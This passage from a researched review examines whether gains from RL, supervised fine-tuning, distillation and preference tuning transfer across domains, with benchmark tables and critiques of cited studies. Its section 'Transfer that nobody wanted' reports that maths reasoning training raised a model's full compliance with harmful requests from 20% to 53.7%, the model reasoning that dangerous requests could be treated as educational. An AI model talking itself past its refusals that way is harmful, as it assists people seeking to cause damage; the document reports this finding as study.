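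Outside maths, scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, stayed almost flat throughout training at every model size, so there was little change to predict. On Zebra puzzles, some of the larger models got worse, particularly those with 14 billion parameters. This agrees with the losses in Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned runs, but not with their general conclusion that maths training helps with puzzles.

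An "almost flat" result could still include a modest gain. Tan and colleagues used only 164 programming problems, 200 science questions and 200 puzzles, so a single score has a margin of error of up to 7 or 8 points. Repeating the training reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but not the uncertainty from having so few test questions. The study is good evidence against a large transfer gain from maths, but it could easily have missed a gain of 1.4 points, like that in Hu and colleagues' Llama run.

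### The same problems, two base models

Cheng and colleagues, whose theory of reasoning strategies appears in the previous section, also tested transfer directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems, then ran four maths benchmarks and 14 others. These are some of the scores before and after training, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
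|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
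| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing the right requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside maths, and on six of those eight, both changed by more than 2 points. Overall, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 and Gemma on only four. Both got worse at following instructions, at spotting false statements, and on two tests of whether a model refuses the right requests, losses that the maths scores alone would not have revealed.

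Format may again partly explain why the untuned Qwen scored just 11.8% on CoQA. The benchmark compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference, so a model that keeps writing after it has answered loses points.

Training seems to have introduced a similar fault on ToolUse. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the original Qwen model responded to a request for facts about axolotls with one correct tool call. The trained copy made the same call, then simulated further conversation and repeated the call, so it failed.

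Other losses were genuine mistakes. In one test of spotting false statements, the trained model accepted the claim that the magazine *First for Women* was older than *Arthur's Magazine*, although the text it was given dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846. The original model had correctly rejected the claim, and both models answered in the required format.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score further, to 30.2%, but its losses in tool use and instruction following grew slightly.

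### One attempt or a thousand

Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each problem on six benchmarks, to measure Pass@1024 as well as Pass@1. Here are the results for five of them, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen Pass@1 | Qwen Pass@1024 | Gemma Pass@1 | Gemma Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
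| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In maths, a higher Pass@1 often came with a lower Pass@1024. The AIME results are limited evidence, though, because each year's competition has only 30 questions. Qwen's Pass@1024 fell on AIME 2024 because of two questions. In 1,024 attempts, the original model solved one of them three times and the other once, while the trained copy solved neither. Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a change at least that uneven half the time.

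The changes were larger on BoxNet, a planning task about moving coloured boxes to their targets. After maths training, Gemma was less likely to solve a task on any one attempt, but the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30 out of 100. It produced 2,819 fewer correct plans for the 16 tasks it could already solve, and 1,011 correct plans for 14 new ones. The training therefore made Gemma less useful for producing a single plan, but more useful to someone who can generate a thousand plans and check them all.

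### What a study of one base model can establish

Three of these teams measured how maths training affected programming, using six base models in total. The changes are in percentage points, and Li and colleagues' figures are for the DeepScaleR data.

| Base model | Study | Change on two programming benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hu and colleagues | HumanEval +3.7, MBPP +4.0 |
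| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hu and colleagues | HumanEval +3.6, MBPP −16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Li and colleagues | HumanEval +11.9, MBPP −25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Li and colleagues | HumanEval −4.9, MBPP −9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, pretrained | Cheng and colleagues | LiveCodeBench +5.9, CodeContests +2.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | Cheng and colleagues | LiveCodeBench +0.3, CodeContests −3.4 |

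The studies used different data and settings, but within each study the two models were trained on the same problems, and their results conflicted on at least one benchmark. A team that tested only the first model could have reported that maths training helps with programming, while one that tested only the fourth could have reported the opposite.

Even the in-domain gain depends on the starting point. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five base models on the same maths data with ordinary GRPO. The gain on MATH-500 ranged from 1.0 point for Qwen3-4B, which started at 80.2%, to 9.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 24.9%.

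Nobody has yet established which feature of the base model matters most. Cheng and colleagues' two models come from different families, and only one was instruction-tuned, so either difference might explain the results. Li and colleagues' code runs show that instruction tuning can matter within a single family. Most of the evidence also comes from Qwen models or their derivatives, so agreement between studies may provide less independent confirmation than it seems to.

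Testing one base model on more benchmarks shows more about that model, but not how the method would affect another. The Llama run refutes the claim that RL on maths never helps elsewhere, because one counterexample is enough. Showing that a method usually transfers requires several base models from different families, preferably with repeated training runs for each. If the company in the first section moves its legal summariser to a new base model, it will have to measure the transfer gain on discharge letters again, even if it keeps the same judgments and training recipe.

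## Supervised fine-tuning, and whether it transfers worse than reinforcement learning

Since RL with verifiable rewards is poorly suited to summaries, the company in the first section would probably use SFT on lawyers' summaries. Many researchers would expect SFT to transfer less well to discharge letters than RL would. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that RL improved a model on altered versions of two tasks, while further SFT made it worse on all of those versions and nearly useless on some.

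Later studies got SFT to transfer about as well as RL, and sometimes better. In several of them, though, the SFT examples came from a model already trained with RL.

### Two games with the rules changed

In the first task, a card game, the model saw four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each number once and equalled 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The second task was to follow written directions through city streets. During training the model gave its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use terms like "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model had all the information it needed.

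Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, and ran each task in both forms. They began with some SFT, then made two copies. One had more SFT and the other had RL, with equal amounts of computing. These are the scores under the changed rules, in per cent (games solved for cards, individual moves correct for navigation):

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
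|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Another test kept the rules and changed the pictures. Training on black suits raised the RL copy's score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2% but lowered the SFT copy's to 13.7%. Training on routes in New York raised the RL copy's score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8% but lowered the SFT copy's to 11.1%.

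RL clearly outperformed SFT, but under the changed rules most of its lead came from SFT's scores falling. RL's transfer gain in the card game was only 3 or 3.5 points. SFT's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation looks too complete to be explained by a loss of navigation skill. A model that kept answering "northeast" when the prompt required "slightly left" would score about zero, even if it could still navigate well.

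The better-performing set-up also included SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed, because the model rambled and the checking program could not find an answer to reward. RL also failed when it started from a copy that had already had too much SFT. The RL set-up also let the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. With ten rounds of checking, the gain on the changed card rules was 5.99 points, but with one round it was 0.48. The experiment compared two whole training set-ups, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to RL itself.

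### A model that ignores its instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, thought the training prompts might explain why supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly. If every training example states the same rule, the model can get every answer right without using the rule, and may learn to ignore that part of the prompt.

They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The SFT examples gave only the correct move, labelled up, down, left or right. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the team kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, success rose back to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was using the move names from training.

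Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved the same way on both tasks. Qwen's results on the card game fit this pattern less well. It solved 23% of games when the face cards counted as 5, but only 1% when the team secretly scored by the old rule, so ignoring the instruction wasn't its main problem in that game.

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. One was to vary the instructions, for instance by replacing the four move names with random words in each example. The other was to include worked reasoning before each answer. These are Qwen's scores, in per cent:

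| Training | Ordinary Sokoban | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, face cards as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts fixed the failures on renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. On the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used, they raised the score only from 6% to 7%. The varied prompts had never given a face card a value above 10, so 11, 12 and 13 were still new numbers. Worked reasoning raised that score to 86%. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures, but in the card game worked reasoning resolved them.

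The comparison with RL is less favourable to SFT than the table suggests. The SFT model learned its worked reasoning from Qwen3-8B, which the team had already trained with RL on the same task. On Sokoban, the RL version of Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles, so it was a weak baseline. With five cards, Llama did better after RL (37%) than after SFT with both changes (23%). The team also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on the test variants, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

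The problem with fixed prompts could easily affect the legal summariser. If every training example says "summarise this judgment for a lawyer", the model may still write for a lawyer when the prompt asks for a summary for a doctor.

### Scores that fall before they rise

The card game and Sokoban are narrow tests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer from mathematics to programming, science and following instructions. They had Qwen3-32B write long worked solutions to 20,480 maths problems, kept only the solutions with correct answers, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B-Base on them for eight passes.

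On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate science questions, it rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. (Most of the paper's other tables give the base model's science score as 41.8%.) These are large transfer gains for a model that trained only on maths, but they took a long time to appear. The team repeated the training with three random seeds and recorded the average scores along the way:

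| Passes through the data | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Average length of a science answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one pass, SFT had produced a small gain in science and a loss in following instructions. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that SFT transfers badly, which is roughly what Huan and colleagues concluded in 2025 after short training. Ren and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the short schedule.

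Some of the dip in scores probably comes, again, from answers that the marking program can't score, rather than from lost knowledge. The tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, and the average answer during the dip is 23,300 tokens long, so many must be cut off before reaching a conclusion. Early in training, the model seems to have learned to write at length without learning when to stop.

Longer training can also lower scores. It did so in most domains, including maths, after 16 passes through the data at a constant high learning rate. The milder schedules did little or no harm.

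### What the examples contain

The same schedule gave very different results with other training data. In three of these datasets the maths problems were the same and only the solutions differed. The fourth used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with long worked solutions. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Training data | MATH-500 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
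|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long worked solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Maths, exploratory reasoning removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Maths, short human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long worked solutions | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions varied in quality and often skipped steps. Training on them cut the programming score almost in half and even lowered the maths score. An experiment that used only this dataset would have produced good evidence that SFT doesn't transfer.

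Countdown contains no science or programming and very little mathematics, yet training on it improved performance in all three. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model picked up general habits from the solutions, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. The gains can't come only from the model writing more before it answers, because the answers were longest when the scores were lowest.

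Weaker models gained much less. After the same eight passes of maths training, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500, from 9.1% to 7.0% in programming and from 14.3% to 9.4% in science. Its programming answers still averaged 28,900 tokens, so it had probably not recovered from the dip. Ren and colleagues describe small models as imitating the wordiness of the examples without the reasoning. But this model gained 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Larger models don't always gain more. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B, but Countdown training raised its MATH-500 score by less than one point.

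Some of the gains in other models are less impressive than they look. Maths training raised Gemma3-27B's science score from 8.2% to 50.3%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and before training the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Learning to answer in the right form would account for a good part of the 42-point gain. This explains Qwen3-14B's science gain less easily, since that model's base score was well above chance.

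The team also trained Qwen3-14B with RL on the same problems, for the same number of updates. The better of two RL versions scored 44.0% in programming and 51.2% in science, 11 or 12 points below SFT. The SFT and RL runs used different amounts of compute, and SFT trained on a larger model's solutions, so the result doesn't prove that SFT is the better method. The comparison is still realistic for a developer who has access to a stronger model's solutions.

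### Matching the number of attempts

In RL the model usually makes several attempts at each problem, but an SFT dataset often contains only one answer per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether that explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem in the RL run. The base model averaged 33.8 across 12 tests outside maths, and RL raised this to 43.8.

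They then built SFT datasets for the same problems from the answers of two models, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the copy of Qwen2.5-7B they had just trained with RL. With one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 34.9, SFT on the RL copy's answers scored 38.7, and SFT on a mixture with 70% from the RL copy scored 40.1.

Next they changed the size of the datasets to match the RL run in three ways:

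1. About 10,000 examples, with one correct attempt for each problem that RL had solved at least once.
2. About 39,000 examples, with as many correct attempts at each problem as RL had produced.
3. About 138,000 examples, with wrong attempts added to match the total number in RL.

With 39,000 examples, SFT came close to RL. It scored 43.7 with 138,000 examples from the RL copy, and 44.4 with a mixture of 90% from the RL copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues say the mixture generalises better than RL, but its lead is only 0.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead could easily be due to chance in the choice of questions. They also trained each version only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, so the results on the two models support a tie.

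SFT on 138,000 examples from Qwen3-14B reached only 36.7, so the number of examples alone did not produce the tie. The data that closed the gap came mostly from the copy trained with RL, so a developer who wanted to replace RL with this recipe would have to run RL first. The recipe could still be useful for passing on what a model learned in one RL run.

### Rare methods or readable answers?

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each attempt and grouped the labels into 138 types, from factoring to graph theory. A few types were very common and most were rare. One attempt per problem from the RL copy covered 101 types, while eight attempts covered 132. Models trained on the larger datasets used rare methods more often in tests outside maths and got more questions right with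 them.

They support this with a theorem about a one-layer transformer. Suppose each question has K valid methods and the test requires one particular method. In the limit of large K, SFT almost always succeeds if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the training examples, and succeeds at most half the time if it makes up 1/K or less. With 100 methods, those thresholds would be roughly 22% and 1%. In this theory, RL learns all the methods equally because the toy model starts out equally likely to use each one. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL instead keeps the base model's proportions among the methods that survive.

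The experimental evidence for rare methods comes from MMLU-Pro and a variant called MMLU-Pro+, which weakens it because some of the SFT models did strangely badly on those tests. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. In the experiment with about 15,000 examples, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. A score so far below chance probably means that most of its answers were missing or in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

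Leaving out both tests changes the comparison a good deal:

| Model | Average of all 12 tests | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL copy's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Without the tests where SFT gave unreadable answers, RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers falls from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the mixture almost disappears. So even with one answer per problem, SFT may have transferred nearly as well as RL on the remaining tests. This check is rough because the tests were excluded after the results were known, and other scores in the average may also have format problems. For example, the base model scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, and RL raised that to 42.9%.

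Format could also explain part of the result on rare methods. Hou and colleagues trained one model only on attempts that used the more common methods, and another on ordinary data. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 455 times and got 40 of those answers right, while the second used them 550 times and got 108 right. Removing rare methods from training therefore cut their use by about a sixth, which supports the idea that models pick them up from the data. It also cut the number of correct answers that used them by almost two-thirds, and a rise in unreadable answers could account for some of that larger drop.

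### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt, as in RL, and a teacher model then scores every token of it:

token score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to use that token there. The method doesn't require the right answer to the problem.

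Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that students scored almost the same whether they were trained on maths problems the teacher had solved in all of four attempts or on problems it had never solved. They conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers.

Transfer depended heavily on whether teacher and student came from the same base model. A same-origin teacher is typically the student itself after further training with RL. With such a teacher, students trained only on English maths came close to the teacher's level on Chinese maths, on long problems made by chaining shorter ones together, and on programming. Training on programming or science prompts also improved maths. With a teacher from a different base model, students improved mainly on the kind of data they trained on. The 14-billion-parameter Light-R1 was better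 at maths than the 7-billion-parameter Polaris, but a 7-billion-parameter student with the same base model as Polaris ended up much weaker when Light-R1 taught it than when Polaris did.

Li and colleagues suggest that a shared origin makes the teacher's and student's habits more compatible. But in these comparisons, the same-origin teachers were the same size as their students and the others were larger, so size might explain some of the difference.

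These gains are also limited, because the student mostly moves towards what the teacher can already do. If a teacher trained on maths is good at programming, the student can learn that skill from maths prompts alone. The experiment shows that skills pass from teacher to student across domains, but the teacher must have gained its programming ability elsewhere, such as from its own RL.

### Transfer that nobody wanted

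A student can inherit weaknesses in the same way. One of the teachers, JustRL, was good at maths but worse at science than the student. Training with it lowered the student's science score, whether the prompts were about maths or science. Developers sometimes try to combine several expert teachers by sending each prompt to the right expert. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't keep the experts' influence separate, and that changing the mix improved some abilities but worsened others.

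Safety can suffer even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests before and after maths training, and used a judge model to count how often Qwen fully complied. The rate rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When they trained on the same problems and final solutions without the exploratory reasoning, it rose only to 23.3%. So the long reasoning caused most of the increase, and it also produced the large gains in programming and science.

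The transcripts offer a possible explanation. The base model often refused at once. The trained model would note that a request was dangerous, reason that it could be treated as educational, and then answer. A keyword search found this pattern in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% afterwards. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. They tested base models that had not had the usual safety training, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a finished product. A developer who tested only maths, programming and science would have seen only improvement.

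### Where the studies agree and conflict

Of the conditions that help SFT transfer, worked reasoning in the training examples has the most support. It helped in both studies that compared the same tasks with and without it, one testing new card rules and the other programming and science. Variety in the instructions, the problems or the attempts at each problem also helps. The starting model has to be capable enough for the method to work, which is true of RL too, as Chu and colleagues' failed runs show.

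Results on repeating training data conflict. Ren and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found that eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000, by 51.7% to 45.4% in programming and 59.9% to 46.8% in science. Hou and colleagues held compute roughly fixed and found that repeating a smaller set of attempts did worse than using all 138,000 once. A model may need several passes through very long solutions before it gets past imitating their length, but neither group tested that explanation on the other's data.

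The two studies also seem to conflict on quality. Poor solutions did a lot of damage in one, but adding about 98,600 attempts with wrong final answers improved the results in the other. This conflict is easier to reconcile, because two language models that graded samples of the wrong attempts judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases, while many of the harmful human-written solutions left steps out. For transfer, it may matter more that an example shows its working than that it ends with the right answer. That would be a problem for the legal summariser, because a lawyer's summary doesn't show any working.

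The hardest disagreement to explain is over which model's answers a student should be trained on. Hou and colleagues and the distillation study both got the best transfer when the answers came from a model closely related to the student. Yet Ren and colleagues got large gains by training Qwen3-14B on answers from DeepSeek-R1, an unrelated model, and by training Granite and Gemma models on answers from Qwen. Length of training might be part of the reason. Hou and colleagues made one pass at a low learning rate, and when Ren and colleagues tried one pass at that rate, the programming score fell by 3 points and the science score didn't change. An unrelated model's answers may take longer to learn from. To test this, someone would have to train the same student on both kinds of answers and track its scores well past the initial drop.

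## Summaries, translations and other open-ended text

Summaries and translations have no single correct version. Older studies score a text by comparing it with one that a person wrote, which penalises good text that uses different words. Newer studies mostly use a language model to judge which of two texts is better, but its judgements may not match what readers in a new domain need. For example, it might rate flowing prose above a bare list of drugs when the doctor wants the list.

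Judges can also mistake length or polish for quality, so a well-formatted summary can score well even if it leaves out important facts. Formatting can cause the opposite error in maths, where a correct answer can be missed because it is badly formatted.

### Seen and unseen categories

Well before today's models, Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of transfer in *The WebNLG Challenge*, where systems turn a few database facts, such as (John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot), into sentences. About half the test inputs came from the ten categories in the training data, such as astronauts and airports, and the rest from five new ones, such as athletes and politicians. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references, on a scale from 0 to 100.

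| System | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT (neural network) | 60.59 | 10.53 |
| Melbourne (neural network) | 54.52 | 33.27 |
| UPF-FORGe (hand-written rules) | 40.88 | 35.70 |

ADAPT ranked first of nine systems on the seen categories and seventh on the unseen ones. UPF-FORGe rose from eighth to first, but its team had written templates by hand for the test data too, so the unseen categories weren't really new to it. Its 5-point drop therefore roughly measures how much harder those categories were, and most of ADAPT's 50-point drop must have come from the categories being new to it.

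By the next challenge, most teams were fine-tuning large pretrained models. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) reported that Amazon's system scored 60.4 on seen categories and 49.2 on unseen ones, a much smaller drop. But a system from the telecoms company Orange, which also started from a pretrained model and scored only about a point lower than Amazon's on seen categories, fell from 59.3 to 23.3.

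### Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval in Russian

The 2020 challenge also had a Russian test, which covered only categories seen in training. Fine-tuned systems did far better on it than a prompted model. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports a BLEU score of 16.6 for ChatGPT, against 52.9 for the best fine-tuned system. Some of that difference probably comes from wording, since the fine-tuned systems had learned from texts much like the references.

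Fine-tuning's advantage reverses on unfamiliar data. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph-to-text Generation Models for English and Russian* (Nikiforovskaya and Gardent, 2024) introduced test sets with varying proportions of unseen entities. *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation* (Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) used automatic scores and human ratings to compare a fine-tuned model with prompting and with retrieval, where the system looks up relevant material before it writes. Prompting and retrieval beat fine-tuning on every unseen test set.

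Prompting slightly outperformed retrieval on most of the datasets, but its text was less fluent. Retrieval's text was less faithful to the input, which would be the more serious fault in a hospital. The study compares finished systems, so it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning made its own base model worse. It does suggest that a company should try prompting a good general model before it pays for tuning.

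Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that including examples in the training prompts could also help fine-tuning transfer better on generation tasks.

### Reddit summarisers read the news

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the DPO algorithm, included a small transfer test. It used people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts to tune two versions of a model, one with DPO and the other with PPO, an older RL algorithm that uses a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared each version's summaries with human-written ones. On Reddit posts, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%. On news articles, the rates were 36% and 26%.

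They took this as initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. We can learn little from it about whether the gains transfer, because they didn't report how the model did on news before preference tuning. The drop may also be partly due to the reference summaries, since a journalist's summary is probably harder to beat than a forum user's.

Their check of GPT-4 as a judge is more informative. People preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the judging prompt asked for concision, but only 47% when it simply asked which summary was better. PPO would have won under the simpler prompt, apparently because GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The team chose the prompt that matched people better on Reddit, then changed "forum post" to "news article" and used it on news without checking it against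 people there.

### Three pairs of domains

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran a much larger test. They started from two models straight from pretraining, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and used three pairs of domains:

- summaries of Reddit posts, then of news articles
- answers to engineering questions, then to cooking questions
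- safe replies to requests about cybercrime, then about violence

The study compared SFT with five preference methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of judgements. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in one step. In PPO and GRPO, the model writes new answers and a reward model scores them. For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a human-written text, so a win rate of 50% means it rated the two about equally.

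These are Llama's win rates on summaries, in per cent, when all the training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

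SFT raised the win rate by 14.60 points on Reddit and by 20.11 points on news, which the model hadn't trained on. Karouzos and colleagues note the improvement but call the result brittle, because news still trails Reddit by 23.50 points. However, SFT narrowed that gap from 29.01 points.

Part of the news gain may come from Llama learning to write a summary at all. A model straight from pretraining tends to continue a text, so the original Llama may often have failed to summarise it. Reddit examples could teach it to do so for any text. OLMo had less to learn. It scored 39.14% on news before the same kind of training and 39.04% after, and its Reddit score rose by only 1.31 points.

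Llama reached 54.90% on news after SFT on news summaries, almost 19 points more than after SFT on Reddit summaries. The shift may explain most of the 23.50-point gap, but the news summaries may simply have been better training material, since they also gave the better result on Reddit (66.20%).

The gap is even more misleading for the preference methods. DPO and GRPO score within a point of each other on news, and DPO scores 27 points higher on Reddit, but the paper warns that DPO over-specialises to its source domain and recommends GRPO for its small gap. PPO's gap is negative mainly because PPO undid the Reddit gain from SFT. The gap would be of little use to a newspaper choosing among these three methods.

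The training stages did matter for news. DPO without SFT first scored 38.29% on news, almost 20 points below the version with SFT. On Reddit it scored 85.17%, not far below that version, so a test on Reddit alone would have missed most of the difference.

### When a small gap hides a lack of transfer

After SFT and DPO on engineering answers, Llama's win rate rose from 54.59% to 60.73% on engineering questions but only from 61.37% to 61.45% on cooking questions, so almost none of the improvement transferred. The gap between the two domains was small because Llama started out better at cooking and engineering caught up. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from gaps close to zero that this task is largely unaffected by the change of domain, but Llama's gains suggest that it is affected.

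OLMo again behaved differently from Llama. SFT on engineering answers raised OLMo's cooking win rate from 57.34% to 64.35%, whereas Llama's fell slightly, to 60.08%. On summaries, Llama gained but OLMo didn't. As with RL on maths, results from one base model are a poor basis for predicting results from another.

This was the only task where the team checked the judge against people. Three annotators per domain compared 60 pairs of answers. They agreed with the judge 62–80% of the time, and with each other about 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. This is reasonable support for the judge, but the annotators didn't need expertise in either subject, so they might have missed the same mistakes it did.

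The judge did seem to overlook engineering habits in cooking answers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers wrote mostly about managing fat and smoke. The team therefore tried a second judge prompt, which asked for a professional culinary tone and penalised engineering jargon. The win rate of the model trained with SFT on engineering answers fell by 3.02 points, but that of a model trained on cooking answers fell by 3.49, so engineering habits can't be the whole explanation. The new prompt may just have penalised the informal way people write on Reddit.

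### Learning from a larger model's summaries

Preference tuning for a new domain normally requires people to compare answers there. Pseudo-labelling avoids that cost:

1. A larger model, here Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes three summaries of each news article.
2. Each of them counts as the preferred answer, and the original human summary counts as the rejected one.
3. The smaller model trains on those pairs, or simply learns to reproduce the larger model's summaries.

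The resulting win rates were the highest in the study. These are Llama's scores after SFT on four kinds of data, in per cent:

| Training data | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, human summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Reddit posts, larger model's summaries | 72.41 | 44.15 |
| News articles, human summaries | 66.20 | 54.90 |
| News articles, larger model's summaries | 95.70 | 83.37 |

The Reddit score is evidence of transfer, and it is 50.73 points above the base model's. The model had trained on news articles, so the 83.37% in the same row isn't evidence of transfer.

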